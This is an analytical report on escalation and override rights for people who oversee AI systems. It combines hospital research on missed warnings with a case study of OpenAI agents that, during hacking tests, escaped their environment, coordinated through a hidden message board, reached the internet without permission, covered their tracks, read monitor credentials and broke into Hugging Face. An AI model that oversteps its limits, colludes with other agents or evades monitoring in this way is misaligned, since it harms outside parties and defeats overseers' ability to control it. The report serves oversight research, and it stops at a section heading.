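# Escalation and Override Rights for People Who Oversee AI Systems

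## What escalation and override rights are

Escalation and override rights determine what a person can do when they see a danger in an AI system. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. Override means using human authority to set aside the system's output or stop the system. Organisations need to make these rights explicit because the people closest to a system tend to see its faults first, while more senior people further from it have the power to change or halt it.

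Escalation and override rights are parts of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when a risk calls for it. Some laws now require oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. But an organisation can make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them any means to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues consider this illusion of control the most serious result of poor design.

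### The people involved

A human overseer is anyone whose job includes watching an AI system or reviewing alerts about it. At an AI company, overseers include on-call security engineers, abuse investigators and researchers who read records of what a model did in training. OpenAI now has automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these alerts. OpenAI published it after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The first-line reviewer is whoever looks at such an alert first. A senior reviewer is a person or committee with the authority to change, pause or stop the activity.

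Organisations that only use an AI system also have overseers. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist checks the software's reading of each scan and can correct it. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns of error across many scans, and a governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. One person may fill several of these roles. Writing the roles down is worthwhile. When Gaube and colleagues did so for an AI hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

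Outside observers do not work for the operator but can still see a problem. Some have formal access. For example, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Most have no such access and notice problems as users or as relatives of a patient. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* describes how hospitals in several countries have begun to give patients and families a way to call for help themselves, which in England is called Martha's Rule.

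### To be heard, to be answered, to stop

People in any of these positions may hold three rights, which discussions of oversight often run together.

The right to be heard means that a concern reaches a senior reviewer who has to consider it. Many hospitals, for example, use an early warning score, which staff compute from a patient's vital signs to judge how urgently the patient needs help. The protocol attached to the score lets bedside staff call for a more senior clinician, as *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* explains. This right is modest but still far from universal. *Pediatric in-hospital life-threatening emergencies and cardiac arrest in France*, a survey of hospitals that treat children, found that 129 of 181 had a clear policy for responding to abnormal vital signs, but only 89 empowered all staff to call for help when they saw a patient at risk.

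The right to be answered goes further, because it obliges the senior reviewer to give the person who raised the concern a decision and the reasons for it. Without an answer, that person cannot tell whether senior staff rejected the concern after weighing it, misunderstood it or never read it, and so cannot judge whether to press on. The right matters most when both sides have seen the evidence and still disagree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think human control is falling behind the power of AI. According to Mint's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, researchers and executives disagree about whether development of the most advanced models should continue. We cannot tell from unnamed sources who is right about the models, but their accounts suggest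 that better access to executives would solve only part of the problem, since some executives have evidently heard the argument and are not persuaded.

Someone with the right to stop or override an AI system can act without persuading anyone first, and explains afterwards. These rights differ in scope. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes overriding an AI system's decision from deactivating the system, and gives its top mark only to policies that provide accessible mechanisms for both. For example, a radiologist who rejects one of the software's readings changes one patient's report, while a clinical lead who suspends the software changes the work of the whole department.

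One person can hold any of these rights without the others. An outside evaluator may be guaranteed a hearing but have no power over the system. An engineer on call may have the authority to pause a training run but no right to an explanation when a manager restarts it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These rules correspond fairly well to the three rights, though a team can respond without giving anyone reasons.

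One reason not to give everyone the power to stop an AI system is that some people would lack what they need to use it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for an overseer from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Escalation is chiefly a remedy for cases where one person has the knowledge and another has the means. The other reason is that a mistaken shutdown may interrupt a service others depend on, while a mistaken request for a hearing wastes an hour of a senior person's time. It is therefore reasonable to grant the right to a hearing widely and the power to stop the system more narrowly, provided that hearings happen quickly enough to matter.

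### The five steps a warning must pass

A warning prevents harm only if it gets through a sequence of steps:

1. Someone, or some monitoring tool, notices the sign.
2. The first-line reviewer judges it serious.
3. The reviewer raises it.
4. Someone with authority receives it and takes in what it means.
5. That person acts on it in time.

The idea has a precedent in hospitals. In *In-hospital cardiac arrest*, Gary Smith proposed a "chain of prevention" with five rings: staff education, monitoring, recognition, the call for help and the response. This report's version leaves out education, which supports every step. It also divides the response into receiving and acting, because a message that nobody with authority takes in needs a different fix from one that a senior reviewer understands but declines to act on.

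Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, although no single step looks bad. Out of 100 real dangers that show some sign, about 59 would lead to action, 10 would go unnoticed, and 31 would be noticed but lost at a later step.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect monitoring tool would raise the overall success rate only from 59% to 66% if the other four steps stayed the same. For 90% of warnings to lead to action, every step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. A second route helps more. If a person who has noticed a danger can report it along two paths that fail independently, the overall rate rises to about 79%. This is an upper estimate because real paths seldom fail independently. For example, both may end with the same busy manager.

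The 90% figure is illustrative and probably too high for some steps. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites estimates that hospital staff fail to escalate in between 10% and 50% of cases. *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards* (van Galen, Struik and colleagues, 2016) provides counts for several steps at one Amsterdam hospital. The researchers reviewed the records of 49 patients whom the hospital had moved unexpectedly from an ordinary ward to intensive care. Nurses had taken 477 sets of vital signs in the 48 hours before the moves. The researchers later computed an early warning score for each set and found that 207 reached the level at which the protocol told the nurse to call a doctor. Nurses called after 125 of these (60%). Doctors took some action after 117 of those calls (94%), which means that 57% of the 207 critical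 readings led to both a call and action.

This figure is close to the 59% in the worked example by coincidence, but it is informative that most of the loss came before the doctor answered the phone. The nurses recorded a correct score for only six of the 477 sets, though the hospital did not then require them to compute it at fixed hours. The result also depends on whether one counts readings or patients. A doctor was called at least once for 42 of the 46 patients (91%) who had at least one critical reading. Some of the readings without a call may have come from patients whom a doctor was already treating.

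A larger British enquiry into cardiac arrests in hospital found failures at every stage. The press release on Wired-Gov, a government news site, reports warning signs in 75% of cases. Among those patients, staff did not recognise the signs in 35% of cases, did not act on them in 56% and did not tell senior doctors in 55%. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be multiplied as in the worked example. The British and Dutch figures both make the chain look weaker than it is across all patients, because they include patients who came to harm but not those rescued by a timely call.

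In one hospital case, ward nurses noticed a problem and raised it, but the warning stalled at the fourth step of the chain. *Recognising and responding to critically unwell patients*, a report by England's healthcare safety investigators (HSIB), reconstructs the death of a 58-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. Staff there recorded her vital signs regularly, but a temporary improvement in her score may have falsely reassured them. After she moved to a surgical ward, nurses tried several times to measure her blood pressure and failed. They tried to reach a junior doctor, who was busy in the operating theatres and did not respond. He learned of the problem about two hours after the transfer, and twenty minutes later the nurse in charge contacted the critical care team.

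### Missed warnings and false alarms

A missed warning is a sign of real danger that a person or system detected but nobody acted on in time. Undetected dangers don't count as missed warnings, because they call for better monitoring rather than better handling of the warnings that monitoring already produces. A false alarm is an escalation that turns out to involve no real danger.

Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that a monitor or rule flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for an alert usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so fewer dangers go undetected but there are more false alarms.

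For the person who answers alerts, a third quantity is more tangible: the share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on how common the danger is. If *p* is the proportion of cases that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the proportion of harmless cases that set off an alert, then

share of alerts that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

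A hypothetical monitor checks 10,000 runs of an AI agent, ten of which are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous runs and only 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives nine real alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 8% are real. If 100 of the runs were dangerous, nearly half of the alerts would be real. A good monitor for a rare danger will therefore send its reviewers mostly false alarms, and they may come to expect the next alert to be false.

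Hospital early warning scores have such a low positive predictive value for severe deterioration that a system that automatically paged specialists would overwhelm them, according to *Variables associated with unplanned general adult ICU admission in hospitalised patients*. In *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) observed ward nurses at two English hospital sites, who challenged both the sensitivity and the specificity of the scores.

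However, an organisation will underrate its callers if it records every call that was wrong about the specific problem as a false alarm. A training manual from Resuscitation Council UK discusses calls to the cardiac arrest team for patients whose hearts had not stopped. Up to a third of those patients die during the same hospital stay, so the callers were often right that the patient was in danger, even though they were wrong about the arrest.

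### Why hospitals are the main comparison, and where it is weak

Hospitals have studied this problem more than anyone else, largely because they meet it so often. *Hospital nurses' knowledge of adult cardiopulmonary resuscitation* gives an estimate of about 292,000 in-hospital cardiac arrests a year in the United States. Hospitals also record the time of each death, arrest or transfer to intensive care, and a researcher can work backwards through the patient's chart to see who knew what. In one year of reports from England, HSIB found 968 serious incidents of poor care for deteriorating patients, and it thought that many more had gone unreported. Hospitals also resemble AI oversight in that junior staff are close to the danger while the people with authority are elsewhere.

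Even so, hospitals struggle to prove that a given arrangement saves lives. *Incidence of cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths in surgical patients* compared patients before and after a hospital introduced a rapid response system, which lets ward staff summon a team with critical-care skills. Arrests and unexpected deaths fell by half, but the result was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed almost 20,000 patients. An AI company with a handful of serious incidents a year has too few to run a comparable test on real outcomes.

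AI incidents differ from hospital emergencies in more than their rarity. Every ward measures pulse and blood pressure, but AI systems have no agreed set of equivalent measurements, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the last. AI agents can also hide signs of trouble, and KJZZ reported that OpenAI's agents attempted to cover their tracks. AI incidents may also unfold too fast for a sequence of telephone calls, which is why OpenAI wants safeguards that operate at the speed of the agents. The hospital evidence is therefore more useful for showing where warnings get lost than for estimating how often an AI company will lose them.

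An agent that does its damage within hours may have shown warning signs for weeks. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the troubling behaviour in late May 2026, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

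## How early warnings were lost before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed computing environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before that. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

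| Date (2026) | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. The leaders of the response do not know about the agents' messages. |
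| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, and staff begin to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |

In a blog post published with the report, OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. These dates and admissions are the firmest evidence in the case, because a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look worse. OpenAI's omissions are harder to interpret.

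### The sighting in late May

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but agents found ways to get both. An internal team observed some of this.

Somebody had noticed the sign, so the first of the five steps was complete. OpenAI has not said how serious the team thought the sign was, whom the team told or whether anyone replied. We know only that, almost six weeks later, the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or what the messages meant.

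That leaves three steps where the warning could have failed. The team may have thought the behaviour harmless (the second step), thought it serious but told nobody outside the team (the third), or told someone in authority who did not take it in (the fourth). A clear rule about which behaviour is serious would have helped if the team misjudged what it saw, but not if its message went unread.

Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it works constantly to combat this. A research team could understandably have mistaken the forbidden internet access for another such case, to be dealt with during routine training. OpenAI also says that novel behaviour by agents does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incident. Researchers who saw the access as a training problem may not have realised that the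 security team would want to know about it.

### The on-call decision of 27 June

The 27 June alert concerned suspicious network activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that agents taking the test were using an internal software service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was not required.

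This is the clearest dismissal in the documented history. The responders had seen the messages and knew which test the agents were taking, so the warning failed at the second step. It may also have failed at the third, because what the responders knew about the messages did not reach the people who led the response eight days later.

It is not clear who decided to let the test continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that on-call staff "determined" that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI said they "advised" this, so someone else may have asked the question and made the choice. A rule that required on-call staff to escalate would have changed little if a senior reviewer had accepted their advice, but it might have changed a great deal if nobody senior had heard about the alert.

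OpenAI has not explained the advice, but a plausible reason is that the test was meant to make models hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Such a test can be expected to produce alerts about suspicious network activity, and most of them may well be false alarms. But this explains the hacking better than it explains the messages. Agents on separate runs were supposed to work independently, and a test of individual hacking skill gave them no legitimate reason to coordinate.

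It is possible to judge the decision without assuming that the staff should have foreseen a break-in at another company. Let *p* be the chance that the activity leads to a serious incident if the run continues, *e* the chance that stopping the run would prevent it, *L* the cost of the incident and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that a needless stop loses one day of testing and a serious incident loses the company thirty days of research. If a stop always prevents the incident, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above about 3%. If a stop works only half the time, the threshold rises to about 7%. These figures are invented, and they leave out all harm to outsiders, which would lower the threshold. It is easy to say in hindsight that the chance on 27 June was above 7%. The people on call did not know what would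 happen, but being unsure was reason enough to stop, even if they thought an incident unlikely.

The staff also did not know how far the agents had gotten. Agents had obtained administrator access to the internal service the previous evening, but according to OpenAI, its responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. The staff were therefore weighing less alarming facts than those in OpenAI's report, though a pause would have given them time to look further.

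The decision is easy to miss in OpenAI's account. The technical report describes it in two sentences, but it is missing from the blog post's timeline and from the report's closing table, which times dozens of events to the minute. The table includes what staff did on 5, 6, 19 and 20 July, so a focus on technical events doesn't explain the omission.

### The July security incident and the restart

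The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the internal service and caused an outage late on 4 July. An alert the next day led OpenAI to open a security incident. This time responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

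Here the first three steps of the chain worked. Monitoring detected a problem, responders judged it serious, and the matter reached leaders with authority to act, who did so quickly. The fourth step failed because the leaders learned that a service had been compromised but did not understand what the agents had been using it for. They repaired the security fault without knowing that the agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions.

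The team that saw the behaviour in late May and the responders of 27 June both knew about the messages and could have told the leaders of the July response. OpenAI has not said whether those leaders asked for earlier reports about the same service, or whether any earlier responder took part in the July response. Either would have given the warning another way to reach them. Looking up the June alert would probably have been enough if the responders had written down what they found.

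OpenAI repaired the service by rebuilding it, which had the side effect of wiping the agents' messages and removing the evidence. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart or said what that person had to check first.

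Restarting the tests looks like the most avoidable of the failures. OpenAI had already interrupted them, so nobody had to argue for a stop. It could have kept them paused for a few more days, until someone could explain why agents had taken over an internal service, and lost only time.

### Detection after the break-in

On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced its security incident, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July concerned activity against OpenAI's internal systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. Responders made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

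According to OpenAI, the activity that set off this alert played no part in the break-in. OpenAI might therefore have taken longer to discover its own role if the agents had left its internal systems alone. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's role first, since its investigators had found traces that pointed to the company.

The warning of 19 July passed all five steps, but slowly. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The response time would be respectable for an ordinary computer fault, but it was slow compared with the agents, and a response that takes an afternoon can still leave them time to interfere with the tools that monitor them.

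### The two employees' e-mails

The warnings described so far come from OpenAI's own documents. The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next also ran the report, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

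Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The reporters saw messages in which the employees set out their concern. Workers who spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk said that OpenAI then added no security measures. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that models could come out on time, but the article does not make clear whether the reporters read this reply or heard about it. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

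OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that the company needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some AI development. In the remarks attributed to him, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of e-mails.

OpenAI's documents show a gap in monitoring of the kind the employees described, though they don't show what the executives said about it. Before the incident, the company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in.

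If the account is accurate, the employees' warning was not quite "ignored", because they reached people with authority and got an answer with a reason. They therefore had two of the three rights, at least in a minimal form. The warning stopped at the fifth step because the executives put the release schedule first.

The e-mails also differed from the other warnings because the employees were pointing out that OpenAI might not notice if an agent escaped, not reporting that one had. This was a warning about the first step of the chain itself. A busy executive can more easily put off such a warning because nothing has happened yet.

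### Would earlier escalation have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". It did not claim in either document that an earlier response would have worked. The headline of an article by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further by presenting this as a claim about prevention.

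OpenAI could very probably have prevented this particular break-in by stopping the tests on 27 June and keeping them off, or by leaving them off after 5 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face from tests that were running after the restart on 7 July. OpenAI was able to stop the tests, since it blocked the test completely on 20 July.

Escalation alone might not have prevented the break-in. A senior reviewer who heard about the agents' messages on 27 June might have agreed with the on-call staff, particularly if senior people were as anxious about the schedule as the anonymous employees say. The July incident is the closest available test of earlier action. Leaders knew of a serious compromise six days before the break-in and fixed what they could see, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. An equally narrow repair in June might have delayed the break-in by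 only a week or two. The leaders did not understand what the warning meant in July, and escalating a bare alert sooner would not have explained it.

A response in late May might have achieved more than one in June, though this is more speculative. During the weeks when agents had their message board and forbidden internet access, OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to this model and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common and the worst forms of unauthorised communication had increased sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Pausing the runs in May and correcting the problem might have made the model less inclined to cooperate with other agents in July, which closing one route to the internet would not have done.

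In August, OpenAI said that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, it replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even responders as slow as those of 19 July would have had ample time to act.

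There are two reasons to discount the result. First, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay tested them on something they had been improved to catch. Second, an alert is only the first step in getting a warning acted on. The staff on call on 27 June had an alert, investigated it and let the test continue. The replay doesn't show what they would have done with a better alert, although OpenAI has since written rules on when responders must pause.

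A separate incident in September is a fairer test of OpenAI's monitors, since the company could not have tuned them to it in advance. A model in training reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a great improvement on July, but DT Next reports that a retrospective review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected.

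Hindsight also affects how readers judge the human warnings. A reader who knows about the break-in picks out the alert of 27 June from everything else that on-call staff saw that month. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had examined and how many of those had led to harm. Their decision would look like a normal error if they had already cleared fifty alerts from hacking tests without harm, but much worse if they had never seen agents exchanging messages before. OpenAI's two accounts do not include these figures.

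A lawsuit may eventually show how the warnings were lost. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Unless many of those incidents happened before July, they are weak evidence of what staff should have expected in June.

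Bonta's central argument puts less weight on escalation. In the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, OpenAI's main mistake came before any of the warnings, and escalation was a last defence that the company should not have needed. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

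The published accounts give the least detail about the human decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, fairly complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI reconstructed its agents' actions to the minute, but did not explain why the late-May sighting was not escalated further, why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue or what persuaded someone to restart the tests. In August it said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

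## Why people who see a problem do not pass it up

OpenAI has not explained why its staff did not act on early warnings, but researchers have often asked hospital staff why they don't act on such warnings. Most of this research concerns rapid response teams. A hospital sets calling criteria, such as a pulse above 130 beats a minute, and requires ward staff to call the team whenever a patient meets one. Staff often call late or not at all.

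### How often staff fail to call

One of two ways to measure the problem is to examine the charts of every patient on a ward and count how often staff made a call for those who met the criteria. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) and *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* (Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2023) both used this method in Victoria, Australia.

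The other way is to start from calls that staff made and count the late ones. *Afferent limb failure revisited* (Tirkkonen, Skrifvars and colleagues) and *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) both use this method. The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* includes a Brazilian study of the same kind.

| Study | Setting | Sample | Result |
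|---|---|---|---|
| Shearer and colleagues | Four hospitals in Melbourne, one day in 2009 | 23 patients who met the criteria, out of 570 | No call for 10 (43%) |
| Considine and colleagues | 36 wards in four hospitals in Victoria, 2016–17 | 2,680 daily chart audits with a reason to call | No call recorded in 73% |
| Tirkkonen and colleagues | One Australian and two Finnish hospitals, 2017–18 | 5,568 patients seen by a team | Late call for 17% |
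| Barbosa and colleagues | One hospital in Portugal, 2013–15 | 285 calls | Late call in 22% |
| Brazilian study in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* | One hospital | 1,148 patients seen by a team | Late call for 21% |

The last three rates are lower partly because they leave out every patient for whom nobody called, so they are a poor guide to how many warnings an organisation loses altogether. An AI company that reviewed only the alerts its senior staff had heard about would likewise miss the ones nobody passed up.

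About nine in ten of the audits behind the 73% figure involved a lower-level trigger, for which the policy required only a ward doctor and a senior nurse. But staff also recorded no call in 68% of the audits where the patient met the criteria for the emergency team itself. Some nurses may have spoken to a doctor without writing it down. Decisions to limit a patient's treatment don't explain many of the missing calls, because at the lower level they were nearly as common among patients who got a call (28%) as among those who did not (32%).

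Late calls are associated with worse outcomes. Tirkkonen and colleagues found that 19% of patients with a late call died in hospital, against 12% of the others. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) found that at a hospital in Bern, each hour of delay was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days. Both findings are correlational. Patients whose nurses call late may be sicker to begin with or on understaffed wards, and Tirkkonen and colleagues could not adjust for staffing. When they separated the late calls by type of problem, only delays in calling about breathing problems were clearly linked to death.

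### Whether staff had noticed the danger

When a nurse does not call for help for a patient in danger, the record does not show whether the nurse noticed the danger. In a Danish survey of 155 ward patients with abnormal vital signs, cited by Tirkkonen and colleagues, staff were unaware of any abnormality in 67 patients (43%) and knew of only some of the abnormalities in another 20.

Shearer and colleagues, by contrast, found that most staff had recognised the problem. Over about eight weeks, they identified 31 patients who had died, suffered a cardiac arrest or moved unexpectedly to intensive care after hours of meeting the criteria for a call without one being made in time. They interviewed 91 of the staff involved, of whom 63 (69%) had recognised at the time that the patient met the criteria and 69 (76%) had been quite or very concerned.

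The two results are compatible. The Danish researchers surveyed patients with any abnormal sign, many of whom were probably not very ill, while the Melbourne patients had been unstable for hours and then came to serious harm. The Melbourne staff also described their thinking after they knew how the case had ended, which may have made them remember the danger as clearer than it had seemed. Together the results suggest that staff overlook many mild or early signs, but that somebody usually knows when a patient is plainly deteriorating.

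A device that measures vital signs continuously and sounds an alarm could help the Danish staff who were unaware of the problem, but it would do little for the Melbourne staff, most of whom already had the information. In the wards that Considine and colleagues studied, nurses recorded at least one vital sign every eight hours in 92% of audits, on colour-coded charts that showed when to call and whom. So missing measurements could explain few of the missing calls, although a nurse can write down a number without taking in what it means.

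Encouragement to follow the policy didn't help either. Considine and colleagues used data from a randomised trit of 36 wards. In half of them, facilitators worked with nurses for six months to overcome obstacles to measuring vital signs and calling for help. The other wards received the policy documents and a notice about free online courses. Six and twelve months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often nurses called.

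### Confidence in managing alone

Of the 83 staff who gave Shearer and colleagues usable answers, 45 (54%) explained that they had the situation under control, the most common reason. Another 14 said that the team already knew this type of patient well, such as a heart patient with a fast pulse on a cardiology ward. About 40% felt that they ought to be able to manage patients on the ward themselves.

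About half of these staff said they had been waiting for a doctor's review, and a similar number said they had been giving treatment or arranging tests. Each of these is sensible, but together they can use up the hours when a specialist team would have been most useful. The policy required staff to call the team while they did these things, but they called afterwards or not at all.

Experience tends to confirm their confidence. Of the ten patients who met the criteria on the survey day and did not get a call, only one later came to serious harm. If that rate were typical, a nurse who failed to call five times would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing a patient harmed as a result. One case is far too few to establish the rate, but people who break a rule meant to catch rare disasters usually see no harm, so they come to believe the rule is too cautious.

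### Fear of criticism, and calls that went badly

Other staff hesitate because they expect to have to defend the call. *Hospital system barriers to rapid response team activation* (2015), based on interviews with 12 American nurses, found that the need to justify a call was the most powerful constraint. System constraints like this one mattered most when a patient's condition changed subtly or gradually. A nurse can point to a blood pressure reading but finds it harder to explain a feeling that something is wrong, even though many hospitals list staff concern as a sufficient reason to call.

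*We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from nurses at a hospital in Ontario. A junior nurse feared that the team would arrive and find a problem she could have handled herself. Others did not want to disturb a team that might be busy with someone sicker. Some had met with disapproval after calling in the wrong way, and one of them wondered whether this put people off calling again. But when team members told a nurse that she had been right to call, she found the next call easier.

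Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed only six nurses, and the interviewer belonged to the hospital's own emergency team, which three of them knew. The nurses may therefore have held back criticism of the team. Interviews like these show that fear of criticism exists and how it works, but they can't show how common it is. Archer, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* and found that fear of criticism delayed action, but this finding also rests mostly on nurses' reports about themselves.

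In Melbourne, fear seems to have affected only a minority of staff. When Shearer and colleagues asked staff how their co-workers would have seen them if they had called, 13% expected a negative or hostile response from nurses and 27% from doctors. Fear may be more common than this, because it is easier to tell an interviewer "I had it under control" than "I was afraid of looking stupid". Even so, an organisation that only reassured its staff that nobody would blame them would miss the larger group who felt no need to call.

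The fear of raising a false alarm is also somewhat exaggerated. Tirkkonen and colleagues found that 63% of patients still had abnormal vital signs when the team arrived, rising to 82% of those for whom staff had called late. Of the patients whose signs were normal when the team arrived, one in eight still went to intensive care or died in hospital.

### Deference to rank

A call to an outside team can look like an accusation against the doctor in charge. One Ontario nurse told Fitzgerald and colleagues that if the doctor had already said to do nothing, calling felt like going behind the doctor's back. A nurse with eleven years' experience said she would now overrule such a doctor and call, but would not have done so in her first year.

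Doctors also defer to senior colleagues. Hong (2023), in *Collaborative practice among general ward staff on escalating care*, cites earlier research in which junior doctors held back because they feared angry encounters with senior colleagues. Junior doctors interviewed for *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* were reluctant to challenge senior decisions. However, staff described intensive care as less hierarchical than some other departments and more encouraging of escalation.

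But rank can't be the whole explanation. In the Brazilian study, 29% of calls by doctors were late, against 18% of calls by nurses. If deference were the main cause of delay, we would expect nurses' calls to be late more often. Doctors may be more confident that they can treat the patient themselves, or they may become involved only after a nurse has spent time trying to reach them. In Melbourne, only one of the 83 staff thought they were too junior to call.

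### Unclear responsibility

Of the 83 Melbourne staff, 25 said that the intensive care team was already involved but had no bed for the patient. They assumed that the specialists were handling the case and that a further call was unnecessary, but were unsure who remained responsible. Meanwhile, the patient stayed on a ward that could not provide intensive care.

Monash Health's *Escalation of care Rapid Review* (2019) lists unclear protocols and uncertain accountability between teams among the barriers to escalation. Nurses in Ontario did not always know whether to ring the rapid response team directly or go through the hospital switchboard, or which kind of call to ask for. One nurse wanted only the rapid response team, but the switchboard operator insisted on announcing a full emergency over the loudspeakers.

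People can be less likely to report a problem when others also know about it, because each can assume that someone else has reported it. Two groups at OpenAI knew about the agents' messages before July. It is unknown whether either group assumed that the other had reported them, but that assumption would have been harder to make if a named person had been required to report.

### Workload, nights and weekends

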